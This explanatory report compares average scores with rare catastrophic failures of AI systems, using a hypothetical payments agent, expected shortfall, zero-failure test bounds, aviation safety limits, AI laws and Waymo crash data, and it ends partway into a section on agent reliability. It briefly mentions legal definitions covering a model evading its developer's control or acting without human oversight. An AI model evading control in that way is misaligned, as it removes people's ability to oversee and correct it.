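# Evaluating rare catastrophic failures of AI systems against average performance in risk management

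## Why an average score does not measure catastrophic risk

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can handle almost every task correctly and still, very rarely, make an error that causes more harm than all its other errors combined. Developers usually report a system's average performance, which is its mean score or success rate over a set of test cases. Risk managers also need to know its tail risk, which is the risk from rare outcomes with very large losses. Banks and insurers have long had this problem, and it now also arises with language models, which generate text, and AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks such as issuing a refund or editing a database.

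*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) describes a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. For an AI system, the answer to the first question is a list of failure modes, which are the distinct ways the system can fail, each with its own cause and trigger. Each failure mode has a failure rate, which is its probability per use (for example, per request or per hour), and a severity, which is the size of the harm if it occurs. The assessor also needs the exposure, which is the number of uses over which the failure can occur.

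### A payments agent and two models

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that handles 10 million payment requests a year, and must choose between two models for it. Model A fails on 2% of requests, and each failure costs $10, perhaps because a refund is slightly wrong. Model B makes the same $10 error on only 0.5% of requests, but on one request in 10 million it makes an error that costs $50 million, such as releasing a huge batch of payments to the wrong account. These figures are hypothetical, but the small errors are realistic. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on simulated customer-service tasks and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

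Model B is the more accurate of the two, at 99.5% against 98%. The order reverses for expected loss, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability:

Model A: 0.02 × $10 = $0.20 per request

Model B: 0.005 × $10 + 0.0000001 × $50,000,000 = $0.05 + $5.00 = $5.05 per request

The expected annual loss is $2 million for Model A and $50.5 million for Model B. A single failure mode accounts for 99% of Model B's expected loss. To reduce Model B's expected loss to Model A's level, developers would have to cut the rate of that failure from one in 10 million to about three in a billion.

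Expected loss can mislead too, because it is still an average. A model that lost $10.10 on every second request would have the same expected loss as Model B. It would be a terrible product, but it could not lose $50 million on a single request. This is why Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. They prefer "probability and consequence", and would keep the whole curve showing the chance of losing at least each amount. Model A's curve starts at 2% and drops to zero above $10. Model B's starts at 0.5%, drops to one in 10 million above $10, and stays there up to $50 million.

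### Value at risk and expected shortfall

A whole curve is awkward to put in a limit or a contract, so banks summarise its bad end with two standard figures. Value at risk is the loss that outcomes exceed only in a stated small share of cases, such as 1%. Expected shortfall is the average loss within the worst stated share of cases; machine-learning researchers usually call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a loss L and a share α:

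Value at risk = the smallest amount v for which P(L > v) ≤ α

Expected shortfall = (1/α) × the sum of loss × probability over the worst share α of outcomes

Setting α at 1% gives the "99%" version of each. For the payments agent, both figures depend on the costliest 100,000 of the 10 million requests in an average year. Under Model A, each of these requests loses $10, so both figures are $10. Under Model B, the 100,000 include the $50 million failure, 50,000 failures at $10, and 49,999 requests that lose nothing. Value at risk is $0 because fewer than 1% of requests lose anything. Expected shortfall is $50.5 million divided by 100,000, or $505.

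| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 99.5% |
| 99% value at risk, per request | $10 | $0 |
| Expected loss, per request | $0.20 | $5.05 |
| 99% expected shortfall, per request | $10 | $505 |

The $0 follows from how value at risk is defined. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) points out that value at risk is the *minimum* loss in the worst cases, so it doesn't depend on how bad the rest of those cases are. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori) gives the example of a portfolio that sells protection, which nearly always earns a small sum but occasionally loses a very large one. If the insured event is rarer than the cutoff, value at risk is negative, which means a profit. Model B follows much the same pattern, with a steady saving on small errors and a rare, ruinous payment.

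To calculate expected shortfall, Acerbi and Tasche average the worst 1% of losses, counting only as many of the cases tied at the value-at-risk threshold as it takes to fill that 1%. For Model B, this gives $505. Averaging every loss at or above the threshold would give $5.05, because Model B's threshold is $0 and the average would include all 10 million requests.

The choice of share also matters. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, show that when all failures together are rarer than the chosen share, expected shortfall is proportional to the mean. This is true of Model B, whose expected shortfall of $505 is its expected loss of $5.05 divided by 0.01. At 99%, expected shortfall therefore adds no information about Model B beyond its expected loss. An assessor who looked at the worst one in a million requests would get about $5 million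 for Model B and still $10 for Model A. For agents that work in many steps, *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) uses spectral risk measures, a more flexible approach that averages all outcomes with chosen weights, so that the worst ones can count for more.

Value at risk also depends on the unit over which losses are counted. All the figures in the table are per request. If the company adds up its losses over a year, 99% value at risk is about $2 million for Model A and about $200 million for Model B, because Model B has a nearly 2% chance of four or more catastrophic failures in one year. The annual figure therefore reflects the catastrophic risk that the per-request figure misses, at least if the assessor already knows the failure rate.

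### What a test shows and what a year of use brings

Usually nobody knows it. If a failure has probability p on each request, a request passes without it with probability 1 − p, and n independent requests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If Model B has a one in 10 million chance of failing catastrophically on each request, the probability of at least one such failure is about 0.1% in a test of 10,000 cases and about 63% in a year of use with 10 million requests.

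The expected number of catastrophic failures in that year is n × p, which is one, but the actual number would vary from year to year. About 37% of years would have none, 37% would have one, and 26% would have two or more. In a year with none, Model B costs the company $500,000 and Model A costs it $2 million. A manager who switched to Model B could easily have a good first year and take it as proof of a good decision.

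The test result is misleading in a similar way. In 999 tests out of 1,000, the evaluator sees about 50 small errors, estimates Model B's expected loss at about $0.05 per request, and concludes that this is a quarter of Model A's. In the remaining test, the $50 million failure appears among the 10,000 cases, and the estimate rises to about $5,000 per request, roughly a thousand times too high. The estimates would be correct on average over very many tests, but an evaluator has only one. Real losses also come in more than two sizes. Where they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme losses are likely enough for a few cases to dominate the total, a sample mean is even less reliable.

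### Why training and benchmarks favour the mean

Developers typically train machine-learning systems to maximise average-case performance, and Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that this can fail to control the probability of harmful tail events. The formula for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training language models on people's preferences, makes the reason visible. In the notation of Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, training maximises

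E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here r is the reward for giving response y to prompt x, E is the average over prompts and responses, and the second term is a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Because only the average of r counts, very safe responses can offset a harmful one. Training also relies on samples, so a harmful response that is never sampled never gets a low reward.

A system can be trained on the tail instead, but the result then depends heavily on a few rare runs. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) notes that mistakes or sabotage in people's judgements of those runs therefore do much more damage than they would in training on the average.

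Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, mostly report a mean success rate. Rabanser and colleagues object that this rate does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare catastrophic harm. Their separate safety score still depends on two averages, since it is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and the mean severity of violations. Severity runs only from 0.25 for a low-severity violation to 1 for a high-severity one, so the score cannot reflect how much worse a catastrophe is. If a $10 error rates as low and the $50 million payment as high, Model A scores 0.995 and Model B 0.99875, and the more dangerous model again scores higher.

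Language models have largely saturated the traditional tests of medical knowledge, but they can still give advice that could cause severe harm. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions in real consultation cases, then checked the models' advice against those ratings. Depending on the model, the advice carried potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a necessary step. These failures are far too common to count as tail events, and the study measured potential harm rather than actual injuries, but it shows that evaluators need to measure severity directly.

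Research habits reinforce the preference for averages. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a 99.9% score is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. In a pilot check of ten AI safety papers, Navaie found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results, although one would expect this field to have the most interest in worst cases. Ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence, but the result doesn't suggest that reporting worst cases is an established habit.

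The mean is still the right measure for much ordinary use. It works when errors are small, independent and recoverable. Model A's failures are small and independent, so the company can budget for them. It can expect 200,000 a year, and in 95% of years the actual number will fall within about half a percent of that. Whether errors are recoverable often depends on people. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a human reviews the output before it takes effect, whereas an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be unacceptable if it acts on its own. Liu and colleagues consider a near-average objective appropriate for casual conversation and creative writing, where too much caution makes a model less helpful.

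### Unusual inputs, random variation and changed conditions

A failure rate of one in 10 million can arise in quite different ways, and the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n does not distinguish between them.

Some failures are rare only because the inputs that trigger them are rare. The model may fail every time it receives a particular kind of request. The failure rate then depends on the users as well as the model, and it rises if new customers phrase things differently or if someone deliberately looks for a request that triggers the failure. The trigger can look ordinary. When Wu and colleagues changed details of their medical cases without changing the correct advice, every model's performance declined.

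Random variation in outputs is another cause. A language model normally picks each word by chance from a list of probable ones, so the same request can succeed a thousand times and then fail. Setting the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero does not fully remove the variation. Rabanser and colleagues did so wherever a model allowed it and ran each task five times, but results still differed between runs. They point to rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the load on shared servers. A test that runs each case once cannot distinguish a model that always fails on 1% of cases from one that has a 1% chance of failing on any case.

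Changed conditions can raise the failure rate for many requests at once. In August 2025, a fault at the AI developer Anthropic began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a different purpose, which degraded the answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the fault at first affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how the company balanced traffic then raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The company's evaluations did not detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The errors were also not independent, since a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again.

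To see how that dependence affects the payments agent, suppose that Model B's $50 million failure occurs only during a particular software fault, which happens about once in ten years and causes ten such failures in a day. The expected number of failures is still one a year, and the expected loss is still $5.05 per request. But the chance of a catastrophic year falls from 63% to about 10%, and the loss in such a year is $500 million.

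## Deciding what counts as catastrophic and how much risk to accept

A company's choice between a 63% chance of losing $50 million or more in a year and a 10% chance of losing $500 million should depend on its risk tolerance, which is the largest risk that an organisation will accept or the law allows. Testing cannot settle that choice. Before testing starts, an assessor needs to know which harm the tolerance treats as catastrophic, the exposure over which to count it, and what frequency is unacceptable.

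In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) place these decisions in the planning stage, before anyone identifies or analyses particular risks. The order matters because an evaluator who has seen the results can choose a definition that lets the system pass. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) call this "risk hacking" in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. They argue that the Act leaves room for it because companies can exempt a system from the high-risk rules if they judge that it poses no significant risk.

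### Legal definitions of catastrophic harm

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). It separately defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text, gives major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors as examples. Neither definition specifies a number of deaths or a sum of money, and the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 2026, left both unchanged.

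*California SB 53* (2025) uses both casualties and financial losses to define a catastrophic risk. It covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

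New York will apply the same test from January 1, 2027, under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The figure of 50 is a political choice, and legislators could easily have chosen another. The version New York passed in 2025 set the line at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An earlier version of California's bill had a threshold of more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. In March 2026, New York's governor signed an amendment that brought some key definitions into line with California's, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the amended text from the New York State Legislature, a fall in share value does not count as damage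 to property.

These definitions exclude many failures that a business would call catastrophic. The payments agent's $50 million failure is a twentieth of the state threshold. Twenty such failures over twenty years would total $1 billion, but the threshold applies to a single incident. Even a $1 billion payment to the wrong account might not qualify, because an honest mistake is not normally theft. A medical chatbot whose bad advice killed 60 patients one at a time would probably fall outside the definition too. In the EU, a single death is enough for a "serious incident", which is a separate term in the Act.

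None of the three laws sets a maximum probability, so a company has to write its own definition and limit, usually for much smaller harms than the laws describe. The payments company might define a catastrophe as a loss of more than $10 million from one cause within one day. Because the definition says "from one cause", ten bad payments during the same software fault would count as one event.

### Per request, per person or per year

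A probability depends on which event it describes. Gasiola and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast of a 40% chance of rain, which can mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar days, or that rain is 40% likely at any given moment, in which case some rain during the day is almost certain. They apply the example to AI systems, where harm can be unlikely in any one interaction but likely over a year of use by many people.

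Model B can look safe or dangerous in the same way. Suppose each of the company's customers makes 100 requests a year, failures are independent, and 20 companies of the same size use the model.

| Unit of exposure | Requests | Chance of at least one catastrophic failure |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 1 | 1 in 10 million |
| One customer, one year | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One company, one year | 10 million | 63% |
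| All 20 companies, one year | 200 million | More than 99.9% |

All four rows are correct, but the right unit depends on who bears the loss. A salesperson would quote the first row. The company needs the third because it has to survive the year, and the model's developer and regulator need the fourth.

An average over people can hide as much as an average over requests. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a detector that is allowed to miss at most one in 100 million people on a railway track. It misses light-skinned people at a rate of one in 10 billion and dark-skinned people at a rate of two in 100 million. If the groups are equally large, the average is about one in 100 million and the detector passes, although dark-skinned people face twice the permitted rate. Wiesbrock therefore requires the detector to meet the limit for each group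 separately. The same applies to a language model that is reliable in English but much less reliable in other languages.

### When nobody can measure the probability

Assessors cannot measure some failure rates at a reasonable cost. Gasiola and colleagues point out that an assessor might have to go through billions of user records or trace harms far downstream. Other events, such as the use of an AI system to create a bioweapon, are too rare to count or have never happened. A simple frequency estimate for an event that has not occurred is zero, so multiplying it by severity gives a risk of zero, however severe the event would be. Companies that rely on this estimate have a reason to collect as little data as possible.

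One cautious option is an upper confidence bound, which is roughly the highest failure rate the data reasonably support. It deliberately overestimates the risk, and it rises when there is less data, so ignorance is no longer rewarded. Gasiola and colleagues do not think any single method suits every case, and recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability.

They also favour a "severity-first" approach, in which the regulator ranks systems by the harm they could do, then estimates probabilities only where that harm would be severe enough. They argue that the EU AI Act already works like this. It bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, because of how seriously this interferes with people's rights rather than how often it goes wrong. A regulator who started with probability might dismiss Model B's $50 million failure,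 at one in 10 million requests, as too unlikely before asking what it would cost.

Severity-first screening helps a regulator decide what to examine, but not how much risk to accept. Older industries have set numerical levels of acceptable risk.

### Limits in aviation and industrial safety

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliners. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets the highest acceptable probability of each failure according to its severity. This probability is averaged over the flight hours of all aircraft of the type.

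| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

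MathPages, a personal website, explains the arithmetic behind the last figure. The aim is to keep the chance of a given catastrophic failure below 1% over 10 million flight hours. Dividing 1% by 10 million gives a limit of one in a billion per flight hour. An aircraft has many possible catastrophic failures. If it had a hundred, each exactly at the limit, we would expect one catastrophe in 10 million hours.

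Manufacturers have to argue from the design that an aircraft meets the figure, because flying one aircraft for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years. If a catastrophe requires two independent parts to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in a given hour is one in 10 billion. This calculation does not hold if the same cause can make both parts fail. The FAA therefore treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It normally does not accept a design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however low the calculated probability. It also warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough, and describes its numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement.

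Software does not fit this arithmetic because it fails through mistakes in the requirements, design or code rather than through wear. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and lets manufacturers rely on "development assurance" instead. Manufacturers write down what the system must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them, following standards such as DO-178. The process has to be more rigorous when the possible failure is more severe. The one-in-a-billion figure thus applies to failures of the aircraft's systems, and no one measures it for the software.

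IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, similarly has four safety integrity levels. For equipment in continuous or frequent use, level 1 covers rates between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per 100,000 hours. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 covers rates between one per billion hours and one per 100 million hours. For a function that operates no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard instead limits the probability that it fails when needed, to one in 10 at level 1 and one in 10,000 at level 4. These limits apply to random hardware failures, while for software the standard prescribes development methods that become stricter at each level.

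A language model has neither parts with known failure rates nor a complete set of written requirements. Wiesbrock notes that developers train such systems on examples instead of programming them with rules, so they cannot find the faulty step behind a wrong answer and correct it. A second language model that checks the first is a useful safeguard, but an assessor could multiply the two failure rates only after showing that the models fail independently. Independence would be hard to show for two models trained on similar data.

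### Turning a limit into a requirement

The arithmetic for an AI system is simple once the company has chosen its unit. Suppose the payments company will accept one catastrophe in 100 years, or 0.01 a year, at 10 million requests a year:

Highest failure rate per request = 0.01 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.000000001

This limit is one in a billion per request, and Model B fails catastrophically 100 times as often. If Model B met the limit, its expected loss would fall from $5.05 to $0.10 per request, half of Model A's. The company would still have about a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a 63% chance of at least one in a century.

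The acceptable failure rate per request depends on the number of requests. If the company grows to 100 million requests a year, the same limit means one in 10 billion per request, and a model that passed at launch may no longer be acceptable. The company also has to divide the limit among failure modes. If the agent has ten ways to cause a catastrophe, each gets a tenth of the limit. Failures that come in clusters need a separate calculation, because a software fault that happens once in ten years is ten times over the limit, regardless of how many payments go wrong that day.

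A limit of one catastrophe per billion requests is far weaker than the aviation limit of one per billion hours. The agent handles about 1,140 requests an hour, so the per-request limit allows one catastrophe in roughly 880,000 hours, which is only about IEC level 1. To match the aviation limit, the agent could fail on no more than about one request in 1.1 trillion. Ordinary testing can't confirm even the weaker limit, because that would take billions of requests.

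### Arguments about numerical limits

A limit on the risk of catastrophic failure can be useful even if nobody can confirm by testing that a system meets it. The FAA began assigning probabilities to system failures in 1982, as designers were adding more functions whose failure could be catastrophic. It wanted to keep this growth from making catastrophic accidents more likely. A company that deploys fifty AI agents, each of which seems safe enough on its own, has much the same problem. With a numerical limit, it can add up the risks and see when the total is too high. A number is also much harder to reinterpret than a phrase like "foreseeable and material".

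Navaie regards one in a billion as a useful analogy, but not a target, for AI alignment, the effort to keep AI systems' behaviour compatible with human values. Alignment researchers lack the records of past failures, well-defined failure modes and fairly stable system behaviour that aviation engineers have. The possible inputs to a capable model are also practically unlimited, so no set of tests covers them all. Navaie would instead require stronger evidence for a safety claim as the possible harm becomes more severe and less reversible.

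This objection is convincing for a risk such as losing control of an advanced model. It is weaker for the payments agent, where everyone can agree on what a wrong payment is and count the requests. Demands for stricter evidence also need a limit. Otherwise, one assessor can keep asking for more tests while another approves the system after a few.

Critics also worry about false precision. A calculated failure rate of one in a billion may be off by a factor of 100 because it rests on a guess about whether failures are independent. But a limit can be exact even when the estimate is imprecise. If a system's plausible failure rate is anywhere from one in 10 million to one in 10 billion, the assessor has not shown that the system meets a limit of one in a billion, and should report that.

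People also disagree about severity. Gasiola and colleagues report that the European Commission considered effects on fundamental rights impossible to express in money. Courts sometimes have to put a sum on them anyway, as when an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully sent abroad. But setting a limit only requires ranking harms and deciding which ones fall above it, so not every harm needs a price.

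Unknown failure modes are a harder problem, because limits set for known failure modes don't cover them. Aviation has no complete answer, but it has a precedent for risks that are hard to calculate. The FAA could not define suitable scenarios for evacuation equipment because so many different events can lead to an emergency evacuation. It instead requires specific design features or reliability demonstrations.

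The payments company could similarly use software separate from the model to block every batch above $1 million until an employee approves it. If the block works and the error does not repeat in smaller batches, Model B's worst failure costs $1 million instead of $50 million. Its expected loss drops to $0.15 per request, below Model A's $0.20, even though its failure rate stays the same. The block would also stop large wrong payments from causes nobody had foreseen.

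## What test scores can show about rare failures

Even with a block on large payments, the company would want to know how often Model B makes its worst error. It could run the agent on many test requests and count the catastrophic failures. The count will usually be zero, and the company then has to decide how much it can conclude from that result.

### The bound from a test with no failures

If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all pass is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate makes a clean test unlikely, so a clean test is evidence against high rates. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the solution of

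(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for a large test this is very close to

p ≈ 3/n

Small tests need the exact formula. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing the skills of people who may use AI, calculates that five runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 45%, and ten show only that it is below 26%. It takes 29 such runs to show that the rate is below 10%.

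For the payments agent, the bound works out as follows.

| Clean test cases | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a year at that rate, with 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.01 |

A test of 1,000 requests with no errors cannot rule out 30,000 errors of $50 million each in a year, though nobody would expect that many. To show that the agent meets the company's limit of one error in a billion requests, the company would need 3 billion trials without an error, or 300 years of its traffic.

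Good systems can also fail the test. A model with a failure rate of exactly one in a billion requests has only a 5% chance of handling 3 billion without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a model would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the limit. The company could decide in advance to tolerate one failure, but that would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, so the test would need 4.7 billion cases. It can't make that decision after seeing the failure, because a company that keeps relaxing the rule will eventually pass almost any model.

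### When the bound does not hold

The formula assumes that every case is a new chance to fail. Suppose the company runs 1,000 different requests 1,000 times each. The million results are useful for finding failures that occur at random. But if a particular kind of request triggers the failure, the test had only 1,000 chances to include it, so the bound for that failure mode is three in 1,000 rather than three in a million.

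The test cases also have to resemble real use. Wiesbrock gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat images and 100 dog images measures 94% accuracy, and one who reverses the numbers measures 86%. With the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could correct the result by reweighting, because both tests include cats and dogs. But reweighting cannot correct for a kind of request that is missing from the test, and rare triggers are the most likely to be missing.

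The system has to stay the same too. Google retired its Gemini 3.5 Flash model in 2026 and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, while Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) were preparing the benchmark of easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. A company that had tested the old model would then have been using one it had never tested. Even a repair can invalidate earlier results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system. They see no way to gain confidence in the fix except by running the repaired software for a long time without failures.

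Finally, the bound assumes a perfect judge, since a failure that the judge misses counts as a pass.

### The case against relying on testing alone

Engineers met this problem long before language models, when aircraft makers began to put computers in charge of flight controls. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails, so testing a single copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would still take about 114 years.

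They then asked whether a tester could extrapolate from the bugs found so far. In one experiment, removing six bugs from a program cut its failure probability from 98% per input to less than 0.1%. If this trend continued, removing 23 bugs would make the program as reliable as required. But finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini show the same slowdown in data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation.

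The argument is weaker for some AI systems than for flight controls. Butler and Finelli assume a computer that processes ten inputs a second, so a limit of one failure in a billion per flight becomes about three in a quadrillion per input. They acknowledge that it might be feasible to test for very high reliability in a system that receives inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. The payments agent handles about one request every three seconds, and the company can run many copies at once. If each test takes three seconds, 1,000 copies could run 3 billion cases in about 104 days. At one cent per case, this would cost $30 million, which is less than a single catastrophic failure would cost.

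The harder task would be to write 3 billion realistic, different payment requests and to know the right response to each. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) explain that faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible but had shifted the doubt to the test equipment and the method of deciding whether an output was correct. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the simulator leaves out something important, no number of simulated cases will remove that doubt.

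### What other evidence can add

A bound from a clean test ignores everything else the assessor knows. The Bayesian approach, which Littlewood and Strigini prefer, starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For someone who starts with no relevant knowledge, they derive a simple formula. After a clean period of length t₀, the chance of getting through a further period t without a failure is

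t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After one clean year, the estimated chance of a second is therefore 50%, so a good first year should give the manager who switched to Model B only limited confidence. The true chance is 37%, whatever happened in the first year. After a clean test of only 10,000 requests, the estimated chance of a clean year with 10 million requests is about 0.1%. The company would need 99 clean years before the estimated chance of another reached 99%.

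Prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. In the simplest version of the model, the assessor treats it as extra time without failure and adds it to t₀. But to conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, the assessor must start with evidence worth 999,000 failure-free hours. The test then adds almost nothing to what the assessor already believed.

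A developer's record is one possible source of such a belief. Suppose a development method has produced n systems and all of them met the target. For someone who starts with no view of the method, the chance that the next system will also meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance of falling short. The calculation is generous because it assumes that the new system resembles the old ones and that someone has verified the ten successes. Both assumptions are doubtful for large language models, since each may have new abilities and new training methods.

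Mathematical proof can support a much stronger belief, but only about a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that such evidence is better expressed as a probability that the software has no faults. This approach suits the software that blocks batches above $1 million, which could be a few lines of code that an engineer can check completely, but it makes little sense for Model B, which is known to have faults.

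Some engineers reject such probabilities because they think they tempt people to delude themselves. Others have used the same papers to defend certification without numbers, arguing that nobody can demonstrate one in a billion anyway. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both groups. They never proposed a universal limit on what testing can prove, although people often credit them with one. They wanted assessors to state how confident they are in a claim, even if that confidence is low. A regulator can then either openly accept a weaker limit or refuse to allow the system.

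### Driverless cars

Driving is a good test of these arguments because companies count both miles and crashes. In a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show that autonomous vehicles are safe. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, gives 275 million miles without a death as the distance needed to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US average at the time. This is the 3/n bound again, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

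Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, has covered almost exactly this distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes (approximate) |
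|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 182 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Human drivers would have had about 57 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, and only three were recorded. Even allowing for luck, a count that low would be unlikely if the expected number were above about nine.

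Waymo has strong evidence about injuries but little about deaths, the worst outcome. It does not report deaths separately, explaining that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the national average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's distance. A record with no deaths would barely be enough to show that Waymo was no worse, and a single death would raise the upper bound on its death rate to about 1.7 per 100 million miles. This comparison is rough because the national average includes freeways and rural roads.

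A count of zero can be misleading here as well. In the Atlanta area, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers because it had none in 8.6 million miles. The upper bound on its crash rate is 3 divided by 8.6 million, or 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would have had a 15% chance of driving the same distance without a serious crash. In Los Angeles, Waymo also had no serious crashes but drove 67 million miles. The upper bound there is 0.04 per million miles against a human rate of 0.15, which is much stronger evidence that Waymo has fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

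The four assumptions matter in this case too. Waymo combines results from many versions of its software, because separating them would leave too few miles for each. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A new city, a snowstorm or a software update could therefore change the failure rate in ways the existing miles do not show.

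Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in the drivers' place, so that it could study fatal crashes without waiting for new ones. The system avoided every crash when it took the place of the driver who started it, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. This is useful prior evidence, but it covers only crashes that humans have had, and an automated system could also cause a crash that no human driver would.

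### How reliable AI agents are

No developer has published anything like 271 million miles of evidence for an AI agent. Rabanser and colleagues made one of the more thorough attempts to measure reliability, but their tests were far smaller than that. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling problems, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They left out another 24 τ-bench tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each of the 15 models attempted every task five times under normal conditions, and further runs used reworded instructions, changed data formats and failing tools.

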